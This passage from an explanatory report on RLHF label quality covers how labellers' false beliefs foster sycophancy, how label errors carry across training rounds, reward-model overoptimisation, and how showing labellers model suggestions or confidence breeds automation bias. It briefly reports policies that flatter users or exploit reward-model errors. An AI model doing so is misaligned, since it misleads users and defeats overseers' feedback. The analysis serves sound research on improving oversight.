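Subtracting a penalty from the score of agreeing answers would prevent the increase. In the example above, a penalty of 0.5 points would keep agreement at 30%. But Shapira and colleagues' penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, so the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement and some way to recognise false beliefs. Non-experts can't recognise false beliefs about subjects they don't know.

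Non-experts may also add to the bias unintentionally, because someone who shares a user's misconception will see the answer that endorses it as correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is strongest when people label answers to prompts they wrote themselves, because they share every mistaken belief in the prompt. Meta's labellers wrote their own prompts for Llama 2, as do ordinary users when a chatbot asks them to choose between two answers.

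The conjecture is untested. A developer could test it by giving the same pairs of answers to the people who wrote the prompts and to other labellers, then comparing how often each group preferred an answer that agreed with the prompt writer over one that corrected them. This would show whether having different people write the prompts and label the answers reduces the bias, but it would not remove the effect of misconceptions that most people share.

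## How do label errors in one round affect the next?

In iterative RLHF, a label error changes the reward model, which in turn changes the answers that labellers compare in the next round. The new labels may correct the error or repeat it. Most experiments on this question use simulated labels or labels that researchers corrupted on purpose.

### One error, followed through the loop

Suppose labellers in the first round wrongly favour answers that open by complimenting the user, and the reward model learns to give those answers one extra point of reward. The starting policy opens with a compliment 10% of the time. As in the sycophancy example, training multiplies the odds of a compliment by $e^{1/\eta}$, where $\eta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The new policy then opens with a compliment 45% of the time if $\eta = 0.5$, and 94% of the time if $\eta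 = 0.2$.

In the next round, labellers can correct the error only on pairs where only one answer has a compliment. These make up 18% of pairs from the starting policy, 50% from the policy that gives compliments in 45% of answers, and 11% from the policy that does so in 94%. The error is therefore easier to correct after moderate training but harder after heavy training, when nearly all answers contain a compliment.

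The new labels will help only if labellers judge the compliments differently this time. That is likely if the first labels were careless mistakes, but unlikely if most labellers like compliments.

### Random errors and shared errors

The simplest model of random error flips every label with the same probability $e$. If careful labellers would choose an answer with probability $p$, its expected share of the labels becomes

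$$p' = (1-e)p + e(1-p) = e + (1-2e)p$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $e = 0.2$, the better answer still wins 68% of comparisons, but the score gap implied by the labels falls from 1.39 to 0.75. The careless labellers in Liu and colleagues' model, who pick at random on some pairs, have the same effect. Half of their random picks match the careful choice, so a flip rate of 20% corresponds to random picks on 40% of pairs.

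Collecting more labels makes it clear again which answer is better. About 380 labels with 68% favouring the better answer are as good for this as 100 labels with 80% favouring it. But more labels don't restore the size of the reward gap between the answers. With a 20% flip rate, an answer that every careful labeller would reject still gets 20% of the labels, so direct comparisons can never imply a gap above 1.39. The reward model may therefore penalise a disastrous answer too little.

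A developer who knew the flip rate could undo the shrinkage by solving the formula for $p$, but in practice the rate differs from pair to pair. *CleanRM* (2026) gives the example that labellers are likely to consistently reject an answer that plainly ignores the instructions. A correction based on the average flip rate would be too strong for such clear pairs and too weak for ambiguous ones.

A shared bias, such as a preference for longer answers, can make labellers rank a worse answer above a better one. If an answer is 0.5 points worse than the other but every labeller gives it 1 extra point for style, labellers will prefer it 62% of the time. The majority is then wrong about 80% of the time with 11 labels and about 99% with 101.

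Errors are especially hard to remove if the policy already tends to make the same ones. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports an experiment on reasoning problems, where the labels are reference answers instead of preferences. The researchers replaced correct reference answers with mistakes the model had made before training. The model's average reward was 149% higher than with correct references, because it already tended to produce the wrong answers. Its outputs also became less varied, with entropy 9% lower on average. In RLHF, less varied outputs would give labellers fewer pairs on which to correct the error.

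### Corrupting labels on purpose

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured how much random label error a reward model can tolerate. Wu used Anthropic's public set of human preference labels, with 160,800 pairs for training and 8,552 for testing. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training pairs, left the test labels unchanged, and trained two small reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters.

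The average score margin between chosen and rejected answers halved when Wu swapped 16.3% of the labels for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. The flip formula predicts that small margins should halve at 25% and larger margins at a somewhat lower percentage. Neither model matches this prediction exactly, probably because the formula assumes a perfect fit to the labels and Wu trained each model on the data only once.

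Accuracy on the test pairs changed much less than the margin. The table shows the results for the smaller model.

| Training labels swapped | Fall in test accuracy | Test pairs ranked differently from the uncorrupted model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | – |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

With 10% of labels corrupted, the model reversed its ranking on about 11% of pairs. Accuracy barely changed, because about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Some of these reversals might also occur between two models trained on the same labels.

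A developer would probably see a larger fall in accuracy than Wu did, because its test labels usually come from the same labellers as its training labels. The smaller model's accuracy started at about 67%. If 10% of the test labels were also wrong, its measured accuracy would be about 63%, by the flip formula. The developer would see a four-point drop but couldn't tell that less than one point of it came from the model itself.

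Large errors can go unnoticed. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, but people found the bug only by inspecting the data months after release.

Wu's percentages are also in addition to the errors already in Anthropic's labels. Wu estimates that error rate at 10% to 15%, based on the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its labellers. If both groups made equally many independent mistakes, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 24%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39%. If 39% of labels were flipped at random, no model could predict more than 61% of held-out labels, but Wu's smaller model predicted about 67%. Either the estimate is too high or many of the errors follow a pattern that a reward model can learn.

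Random errors can also make a reward model depend more on simple features such as length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. Swapping labels also compressed the scores, so the number of extra points for a longer answer may not have grown. But length had more influence on which answer scored highest, so a developer who uses the reward model to pick the best of several answers will get longer ones.

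### Errors on close pairs

Wu also tested whether it matters which labels are wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score margins left both reward models with almost no signal. The smaller model reversed its ranking on 40% of test pairs, compared with 20% when Wu swapped a random 30% of labels and 23% for the 30% with the largest margins.

This is surprising, because a reversed label on a clear pair should push the reward model further in the wrong direction. Wu suggests that the reward model learns disproportionately from close pairs, but doesn't test this explanation. The reward model may need many close pairs to learn finer distinctions.

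Labellers who can't tell two answers apart would do less harm than this test suggests, because Wu reversed every label in the group and guessing reverses only about half. The test is a better model of labellers who share a bias strong enough to make them choose the worse answer in most close pairs. That risk grows as close pairs become more common.

### From a corrupted reward model to worse answers

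To test whether corrupted labels lead to worse output, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model trained on corrupted labels selected the answer it scored highest, and the reward model trained on uncorrupted labels then scored that answer. Selecting with the uncorrupted model raised the score by 0.335 points. The gain shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50% corruption, although the score each reward model gave its own selection kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

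The result at 50% was inevitable because those labels contain no information about quality. The rise in the models' own scores was also inevitable, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. The decline at lower levels of corruption is more informative, but the test favours the uncorrupted model because that model also scored the responses it selected. Wu never trained a policy on the corrupted rewards, so the experiment doesn't show what happens in a second round.

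### Is high agreement better for training?

A developer might try to limit errors by training only on pairs where labellers agree. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this with human preference labels from OpenAI's project on summarising Reddit posts. They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons from pairs that several people had labelled. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a balanced range, and one was a random sample.

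The reward model trained on a range of agreement was the most accurate on held-out comparisons, and the one trained on low agreement was clearly the worst. The researchers also compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives the rank correlation for each model at its most accurate point in training.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
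|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

A reward model trained on high-agreement pairs was good at judging factual consistency but weaker at judging coherence and relevance. Gooding and Mansoor think that when everyone agrees on a pair, the two summaries often differ in obvious ways, so a reward model can learn to rank them from superficial features. They also used the reward models to train a small summariser, which they scored by word overlap with human-written summaries, a crude test of quality. The training set with a range of agreement led to the best scores and the low-agreement set to the worst.

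The advantage over random sampling is uncertain. The random set had a similar spread of agreement, and it did better on two of the four qualities. The test comparisons were also a random sample, which favours training sets with a realistic mix. The evidence is stronger that low-agreement pairs make poor training data on their own.

Selecting for agreement wouldn't remove shared errors in any case, because labellers who share an error agree on it.

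### Random errors over three rounds

*TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) gives the most direct evidence on how random label flips affect later rounds. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. In each round, DPO penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model, which in the usual iterative version is the previous round's policy.

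The first round used 12,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons. In later rounds, a large reward model labelled pairs of answers from the latest policy. Fu and Xue flipped a fixed share of the labels in every round. The table shows how often another AI model preferred the trained policy's answers to those of the 3-billion-parameter starting model.

| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
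| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

The steady decline at 70% is expected, because most of the labels marked the worse answer as better. The lower rates matter more to a developer. The drop from flipping 30% of labels grew from 5.2 points in the first round to 6.6 in the second and 10.7 in the third. At 10%, the fall between the second and third rounds could be chance, because each figure has a margin of error of roughly 3 points with about 1,000 test prompts.

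These results suggest that random errors can accumulate even when most labels are right. The flip formula assumes enough labels for errors to average out, but a policy trained on 12,000 comparisons can fit some of the individual mistakes. Using that policy as the next reference then penalizes changes that would undo those mistakes.

Fu and Xue address this by using a weighted average of the current and earlier policies as the reference. With 10% of labels flipped, this raised the third-round result from 59.7% to 68.4%. But it helped almost as much with no labels flipped, raising the result from 63.9% to 70.8%, so most of the benefit probably comes from steadier training in general. With half the labels flipped, it made little difference.

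### What to carry into the next round

Even with perfect labels, a policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes about unfamiliar answers. Its score then keeps rising while its answers get worse, which is called overoptimisation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied whether further rounds fix this.

The experiment ran for four rounds, with a 410-million-parameter policy and much smaller reward models. In place of people, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled answers to 1,000 instructions in each round, and its scores served as the measure of true quality. Most versions had eight runs with different random seeds.

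More rounds reduced overoptimisation. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, this no longer happened in the versions that restarted from the original model. For most methods, the improvement levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

The choice of training data made a large difference. Pooling the labels from every round worked best, and using only the latest labels worked less well. A sample from all rounds, the same size as a single round, did only slightly better than the latest labels, so pooling seems to help mainly by giving the reward model more data. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did not match pooling with the smallest models, but some ways of combining them came close with larger models.

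Restarting the policy from the original model in every round was also safer than continuing from the latest one. Policies that continued from the latest version overoptimised in the second round and did not recover, and their average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Policies that started each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its result improved steadily, but the worst runs still did not recover.

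The compliment example shows one reason restarting helps. Suppose labellers give compliments a half-point bonus in every round, and $\eta$ is 0.5. Restarting from the original model each round raises the share of answers with a compliment from 10% to 23%, however many rounds there are. Continuing from the latest policy, with the penalty measured from that policy, raises the share to 86% after four rounds.

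Wolf and colleagues tested whether repeated rounds correct a reward model's errors. Their experiment could not show whether rounds also correct labellers' errors, because their simulated labeller was right by definition. The rounds brought the policy closer to that labeller's judgements, and would presumably do the same if the labeller preferred confident falsehoods.

### When labellers often choose wrongly

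*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studied labellers who make many mistakes. In the main experiments, a small language model wrote example answers for a larger one to imitate (supervised fine-tuning). The small model then compared the larger model's own answers. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely.

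Larger models trained to imitate examples written by small models outperformed those small models, but did worse than models trained on correct examples. Several rounds of DPO on the small model's comparisons then brought little or no improvement, and sometimes made the policy worse. DPO with perfectly accurate comparisons did improve the same starting model on the mathematics task, so errors in the small model's comparisons were a large part of the problem.

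When the penalty for moving away from the reference model was small, the policy overoptimised the mistaken preferences. A large penalty prevented this but kept the policy too close to a starting model that had learned errors from its examples. Even the reported DPO results depended on keeping only the 15% of comparisons about which the small model was most confident. On the mathematics task, accuracy after one round was 36% with this filter and 32% without it.

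Ye and colleagues propose using the comparisons to improve the example answers instead. Each round of their method, iterative label refinement, has four steps:

1. The developer splits the examples into two halves and trains a model on each.
2. Each model writes alternative answers for the half it hasn't seen, so it can't simply repeat memorised mistakes.
3. A labeller compares each original answer with its alternative. The alternative replaces the original if the labeller prefers it, up to a limit of 15% of the examples per round in the main experiments.
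4. The developer trains a new model from scratch on the revised examples.

A wrong choice leaves one bad example in the data, which a later round can replace. No policy carries over between rounds. The method outperformed DPO in all four simulated settings, but accepting alternatives without the comparisons made the models worse.

The researchers then ran two rounds with people recruited online, who had one or two minutes to write each example and 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. Label refinement again improved the model more than DPO did, but with these human labels DPO did produce some gains. With a small penalty, the model improved quickly under DPO and then levelled off, and with a large one it improved slowly. This pattern resembled the simulations with unreliable examples but accurate comparisons, so people seem to have compared the answers fairly well despite the time limit.

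This is a rare case in which people labelled the answers of successive models, but there were only two rounds, and the instructions were mostly within the participants' ability. A hurried person may still spot an error that someone without the relevant knowledge would miss however long they took. Label refinement also works only if labellers choose the better answer more often than not. If they share a bias towards well-written but false answers, the method will gradually fill the examples with such answers.

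### When rounds correct errors

Further rounds are most likely to correct a reward model's mistakes about unfamiliar answers, if labellers judge those answers well. They can also reduce the share of random label errors if the developer pools the labels from all rounds and restarts the policy. For example, if four rounds have the same number of labels, and 30% are wrong in the first round and 10% in each of the next three, the pooled error rate is 15%.

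Errors that labellers share usually persist or grow from one round to the next. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect a bias caused by labellers' working conditions to carry over from the labels into the reward model and later training. More rounds can reduce some biases, but Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, found that iterative RLHF couldn't remove a bias linked to answer quality without making the answers worse.

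Pooling labels across rounds becomes a disadvantage once a developer has fixed a shared bias. In the earlier pair, a style bonus led 62% of labellers to prefer the worse answer. After the labellers are retrained, only 38% prefer it. If the developer pools two biased rounds with two equally large corrected ones, the labels split 50–50, and the reward model learns to score the two answers equally. To benefit fully from the correction, the developer has to discard the old labels, give them less weight or have people label those pairs again.

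## Does showing labellers the model's confidence improve their labels?

No published experiment appears to have shown a model's confidence to randomly chosen RLHF labellers while others compared answers without it. The evidence comes from other labelling tasks, in which people checked facts, read tables or sorted texts with help from an AI system. They often followed the system's verdict when it was wrong, and in the most relevant study, showing a confidence figure beside the verdict didn't prevent this.

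In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), people gave preferences about behaviour in a simple grid world. Some first learned to judge behaviour by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible choices. When the learning algorithm also assumed that people judged by regret, this group's labels led to near-optimal behaviour more often than labels from people who had learned no particular rule. Training can evidently change how people label, but the experiment didn't test showing labellers the model's confidence.

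### What the screen could show

A developer could show labellers which answer the reward model prefers. This is called a label suggestion, and it doesn't need a number. The developer could also show the reward model's confidence in that preference, so that a score gap of 0.8 might appear as "answer A, 69%". A third option is to show the confidence that the answering model states in its own answer, such as "I am 90% sure".

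The reward model's 69% is a prediction of how often labellers will choose the answer it scores higher. It is well calibrated if they choose that answer in about 69% of the pairs where it gives that figure, but the answer may actually be better in a different share of those pairs. If most labellers overrate long answers, even a perfectly calibrated reward model will assign high confidence to some long answers that are worse, and showing that confidence will spread the same mistake to new labellers.

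A model's calibration can also go out of date between rounds. Meta's November reward model for AI characters predicted the December labels much less accurately than its successor did. But any confidence scores shown to labellers in December would have had to come from the November model, because the successor was trained on the December labels.

An answering model can state high confidence as easily as it can adopt an assertive tone. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that every reward model tested favoured answers with high confidence scores, even when the researchers had attached the scores at random. The test involved reward models rather than labellers, but training a policy on such a reward model would encourage it to state high confidence every time, and labellers would then learn little from the score.

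### How strongly people follow suggestions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 people recruited through Prolific. In the main task, people marked which of 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, appeared in 200 excerpts from conversations about Covid-19 in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt. Without suggestions, the themes that a majority chose overlapped with GPT-4's choices by 40%. When people saw GPT-4's choices first, the overlap rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them.

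These themes have no gold labels, so the shift doesn't prove that the labels got worse. But it can change researchers' conclusions. The majority found the theme "basing decisions on data" in four excerpts without suggestions and in 19 with them.

The suggestions also improved several figures that developers might take as signs of quality. When the software highlighted GPT-4's choices in advance, the overlap among all five people's chosen themes rose from 8% to 38%. In the main task, people who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers. GPT-4 also seemed more accurate when scored against the assisted labels, with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.79, compared with 0.47 against the unassisted ones. The suggestions didn't save time, although people who saw them had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

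People might follow label suggestions more as they come to trust them. Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) looked for this effect in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, over two rounds with 21 social science students whose only training was written guidelines. The students decided whether each German tweet supported, opposed, neutrally mentioned or was unrelated to measures against Covid-19. Each round had 100 tweets, including 30 with expert labels.

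The researchers randomly assigned 21 students to three groups of seven. One group worked without suggestions. Another saw suggestions from a model the researchers had trained on 200 expert-labelled tweets. The last group started with the same model, but in the second round the researchers repeatedly retrained it for each student, adding that student's own labels to the training data.

| Group | Accuracy, round 1 → round 2 | Agreement (kappa) | Suggestions accepted |
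|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 74% → 68% | 0.48 → 0.47 | – |
| Fixed model | 90% → 92% | 0.76 → 0.81 | 73% → 72% |
| Retrained model | 84% → 82% | 0.62 → 0.67 | 68% → 69% |

The stable acceptance rates suggest that students didn't become less critical over 200 tweets. The gains in accuracy are harder to interpret. They come from the expert-labelled tweets, on which 94% to 97% of the model's suggestions were right, probably because it had trained on those tweets. A student who accepted every suggestion would have scored higher than the average student. The model was right only 68% of the time on expert-labelled tweets held out of training, but the study doesn't measure how accurate students were when so many suggestions were wrong.

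The researchers also excluded a student who had accepted almost every suggestion in less than a second per tweet. This made sense for building a dataset, but it removed the clearest case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly.

The group with the retrained model came closest to an RLHF loop, because any mistakes a student accepted were used to train the model that made the next suggestions. Acceptance of suggestions didn't rise on average, but it varied considerably between students. Each student gave at most 70 new labels, which was too few to show whether such mistakes build up.

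### Who catches the wrong suggestions?

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 2,784 people on Prolific caught errors in figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from ten tables in companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves. Participants either accepted each figure or flagged it as wrong, and the researchers scored them on the last seven tables. Four of those seven came with a wrong figure, because measuring how well people catch errors requires showing them plenty of wrong suggestions.

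The researchers randomly varied three things:

- Some people had to type the right figure whenever they flagged one as wrong.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Half the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of their £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

People missed 18% of figures with a typing error and about 23% of figures from the wrong year or emissions category. They missed 69% of the errors they could catch only by understanding the task's definitions. In one technical table, the suggested figure was right, but only 21% of people handled it correctly.

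The study gives the overall rates of missed and needless corrections only in charts, but its other results allow a rough estimate. If the four scored errors were a typing error, a wrong year, a wrong category and a misapplied definition, people missed about a third of them. Overall accuracy was about 67%, which implies that people also needlessly flagged about a third of the correct figures, mostly in that one technical table.

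People who had to type a correction flagged fewer figures, so they missed more errors but made fewer needless corrections. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. A developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed that people were flagging less. An RLHF interface that required labellers to write a reason only when they disagreed with the reward model might similarly discourage disagreement.

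Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or people may already have been doing their best. Three wrong suggestions in a row didn't make people noticeably more careful, which suggests that labellers may not work out for themselves how far to trust a system.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic factors did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views were more accurate and missed fewer errors, although they also flagged more correct figures as errors.

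Recruiting sceptics on this evidence would be risky, because four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, which favoured suspicion. Someone who flagged every suggestion would have scored 57%, compared with 43% for someone who accepted them all. With a system that is usually right, the sceptics' needless corrections could outweigh the extra errors they catch. The study also had no group without suggestions, so it doesn't show whether the suggestions helped or hurt overall.

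Preference labellers may find it even harder to reject a suggestion. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) distinguishes labelling tasks that tend to be objective from human feedback that tends to be subjective, such as choosing the better of two responses. Someone checking emissions can find the right figure in the table, but a preference labeller often has no similar source to check a suggestion against.

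### What a confidence figure adds

None of these experiments showed labellers the model's confidence. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that doing so might reduce the influence of suggestions, but they didn't test this. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested showing confidence on a fact-checking task at Google DeepMind (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025).

People judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI checker could help them by searching the web, quoting evidence, reasoning about it and giving a verdict. The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted results. They defined the checker's confidence as the share of the remaining results that gave the most common verdict. This measure was fairly well calibrated.

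The checker was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for a typical person. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right on 60.5%, while the majority verdict of several people was right on 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore focused on these sentences when they tested the displays.

They split participants into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. The main text doesn't say whether the split was random. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of the checker's output. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for some of the groups.

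| What people saw | When the checker was right | When the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict only | Higher than working alone | No significant difference |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher than working alone | Lower than working alone |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Lower than working alone |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Lower than working alone |

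Only the display that showed evidence without a verdict significantly improved overall accuracy, which reached 73.3%. The fuller displays helped more when the checker was right, but made people less accurate when it was wrong.

The confidence figure seems to have made little difference. When the checker was wrong, accuracy fell with the verdict and confidence figure shown together, and also with the verdict alone. The first fall was barely statistically significant and the second narrowly missed significance. This doesn't show that the figure did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. People followed wrong verdicts too often even though the checker's confidence on these sentences was low.

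The experiment left out sentences on which the checker's confidence was above 75%, so it couldn't show whether people benefit from seeing a wide range of confidence levels. Confidence figures could be more useful if they helped people tell verdicts that are nearly always right from those that are little better than guesses. But Jain and colleagues cite earlier studies in which numerical confidence didn't reliably help people decide when to trust a system, and sometimes made them rely on it too much. They also cite work suggesting that expressing uncertainty in words may be more effective.

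The most worrying result for a process with many rounds came from a later wave of the experiment, when participants had more practice. Individuals working alone now judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer helped them on the low-confidence sentences, and the fullest display, with verdicts and confidence, made them significantly less accurate, reducing the odds of a correct judgement by about 27% in the paper's regression. Practice may not explain all of the change, because the better participants may have been more likely to stay. Either way, a display that is harmless in the first round may reduce accuracy in later rounds.

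A confidence display is most likely to help when the confidence is well calibrated and the labeller has information the model lacks. Both conditions partly held in this task, since people's accuracy fell less than the checker's as its confidence fell. A labeller who can open a link or test a recipe also has such information. A non-expert comparing two legal memos may have none, in which case seeing that the reward model's confidence is low doesn't help them find the better memo.

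### The corrections that a loop loses

In an ordinary labelling project, a display that raises overall accuracy may be worth having even if people follow some wrong suggestions. In RLHF, however, developers collect new labels partly to correct the reward model, and showing labellers that model's suggestions makes them less likely to correct its mistakes.

Suppose a labeller working alone is right on 70% of pairs and the reward model is right on 75%. The labeller sees the reward model's choice, adopts it in 40% of cases, and judges as before in the rest. Overall accuracy rises slightly:

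$$0.4 \times 75\% + 0.6 \times 70\% = 72\%$$

However, when the reward model gets a pair wrong, a labeller who adopts its choice gets it wrong too. The labeller can be right only when judging independently, which happens 60% of the time, so accuracy on these pairs falls from 70% to 42% ($0.6 \times 70\%$).

Out of 1,000 pairs, the labeller now gets 90 more right among the 750 that the reward model already ranked correctly, and 70 fewer among the 250 that it ranked wrongly. The extra correct labels mostly confirm what the reward model already predicts, while the lost ones would have helped to correct it.

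The calculation assumes that every pair has a right answer and that the labeller adopts wrong suggestions as often as right ones. The second assumption is probably too pessimistic, because people notice some errors. The calculation also assumes that the labeller, working alone, is equally accurate on the pairs the reward model gets right and the pairs it gets wrong. This is probably too optimistic, because the reward model learned from labellers and shares some of their mistakes. If the labeller alone would be right on only 50% of the pairs the reward model gets wrong and 77% of the others, the display lowers their accuracy on the first group from 50% to 30%. Overall accuracy still rises from 70% to 72%, which hides this drop.

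An adoption rate of 40% is plausible. In the fact-checking study, people who saw the fullest display were right 84% of the time when the checker was right, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. The same formula would give an adoption rate of about 44%, although some of the improvement must have come from the evidence on the screen.

When labellers adopt the model's suggestion more than about 29% of the time, they choose the wrong answer more often than the right one on pairs that the reward model gets wrong. Collecting more labels per pair then makes the majority label less accurate on those pairs. If 11 people label each pair independently without suggestions, the majority corrects 92% of the reward model's errors. If they see the display and adopt its suggestion 40% of the time, the majority corrects fewer than 30%.

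Meanwhile, the usual measures of quality improve. If labellers also make their errors independently of each other and of the reward model, two of them agree on 58% of pairs without the display and 66% with it. The reward model predicts 60% of the unassisted labels and 76% of the assisted ones, although it hasn't changed. GPT-4 scored higher against assisted labels because of the same kind of contamination.

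A calibrated confidence figure could reduce the loss if labellers used it well. Suppose the reward model is right on 90% of pairs in one half of the data and 60% in the other, and the display shows which half each pair is in.

| Labeller's behaviour | Accuracy on all pairs | Accuracy on pairs the reward model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 70% | 70% |
| Adopts 40% of all suggestions | 72% | 42% |
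| Adopts 60% of confident suggestions and 20% of the others | 75% | 50% |
| Adopts every confident suggestion and none of the others | 80% | 56% |

Showing labellers the model's confidence helps here compared with showing only its suggestions, but even a labeller who uses the confidence perfectly corrects fewer of the reward model's errors than one who labels without the model's help. All the missed corrections are on pairs where the reward model is confidently wrong. These errors can be especially harmful because training pushes the policy towards answers with high scores. Showing confidence therefore makes more sense for building the most accurate dataset possible than for correcting the reward model that produced the suggestions.

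### Showing confidence later, or only using it to choose pairs

A developer can avoid much of this problem by collecting a label before showing the model's opinion. Jain and colleagues cite evidence that requiring an initial decision can reduce over-reliance. If the labeller then switches to a worse label, the first one is still available for training and testing the reward model. The software should save the first label automatically, because Wu found that labellers didn't notice when researchers swapped their preferences.

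Even if labellers see the reward model's choice only after labelling each pair, they may learn what it favours and start to anticipate it, so their later labels may not be independent. OpenAI used feedback in this way to teach its summary labellers the researchers' standards, but feedback from a reward model would also teach labellers its mistakes. If the developer hid the model's choices from a random share of labellers throughout the project, it would have a comparison group that hadn't learned from them.

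For factual answers, showing labellers evidence without a verdict has the best experimental support, though the benefit may be smaller than it first appears. Accuracy across all the sentences was 91.3% when the AI checker judged those it was confident about and several people who were shown evidence judged the rest. The same arrangement without evidence had earlier reached 89.3%, but it reached 90.3% once people had more practice. Up to half of the two-point gain could have come from practice.

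A developer can also hide the reward model's confidence from labellers and use it only to choose which pairs they label. In the example above, labellers who judged only the uncertain half of the pairs, without seeing any suggestions, would correct 140 of the reward model's 250 errors. The labeller who used the display perfectly would correct the same number but make twice as many comparisons. The confident half contains 50 of the 250 errors, so the developer would also need to include a random sample of confident pairs, without telling labellers which ones they are.

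## Does letting labellers revise their labels improve them?

Revision can improve labels, but the best evidence comes from people who saw something new before they revised. In one experiment, people who looked at their own answers again did better only if they also saw a more accurate person's answer. Most of the research involves tasks such as identifying birds or checking facts, not RLHF preference labelling.

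Labellers can revise a label by looking at the choice again, either immediately or after hours or days. They can also reconsider it after seeing another person's or a model's judgement, or discuss a disputed pair with a colleague until they agree. For Llama 3, Meta also had labellers improve the answer they had chosen, which adds a third answer but leaves the original choice unchanged.

### Corrections minus new mistakes

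Revision corrects some wrong labels and spoils some right ones. If a share $w$ of labels is wrong at first, and labellers correct a share $c$ of those and spoil a share $s$ of the others, accuracy changes by

$$wc - (1-w)s$$

Suppose 30% of labels are wrong, and labellers revising their work correct 30% of the wrong labels but also change 5% of the right ones to wrong. The corrections add 9 percentage points to accuracy and the new errors subtract 3.5, so accuracy rises from 70% to 75.5%. If only 10% of labels are wrong at first, the same rates add 3 points and subtract 4.5, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%. A review step that helps beginners could therefore make good labellers less accurate, unless good labellers are also less likely to change right labels to wrong ones.

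With only two answers to choose from, revision raises accuracy if more than half of the changed labels are corrections. In the first example, labellers changed 12.5% of labels, and 72% of the changes were corrections. The number of changes alone doesn't show whether revision helped. A labeller who judged every pair afresh with the same 70% accuracy and made independent mistakes would change 42% of the labels without improving accuracy.

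A gain of 5.5 points can matter a lot when several people label each pair. If labellers make mistakes independently, a majority of five with 75.5% accuracy is right about 90% of the time, the same as a majority of nine with 70% accuracy. Having five labellers revise their labels therefore takes less total time than adding four more labellers, provided the second look takes less than 80% as long as the first. But if all five revise after seeing the same hint, their mistakes are no longer independent and the majority is less reliable.

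### Looking again

Kobayashi, Morita and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study on Short- and Long-Term Effects of Self-Correction*, asked 196 people on a Japanese site for small paid tasks to match pictures of birds to one of four similar species. Each person then saw every picture again with their choice and could change it. One half saw only this, while the other half also saw an answer from someone in the most accurate fifth of the first group.

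Accuracy didn't change significantly for people who saw only their own choice, but it rose for those who also saw the other answer. Both groups had scored about 83% on a test beforehand. If most of their remaining errors came from not knowing the species, looking again gave them no new information to correct those errors. A second look should help more with careless slips, such as clicking the wrong button.

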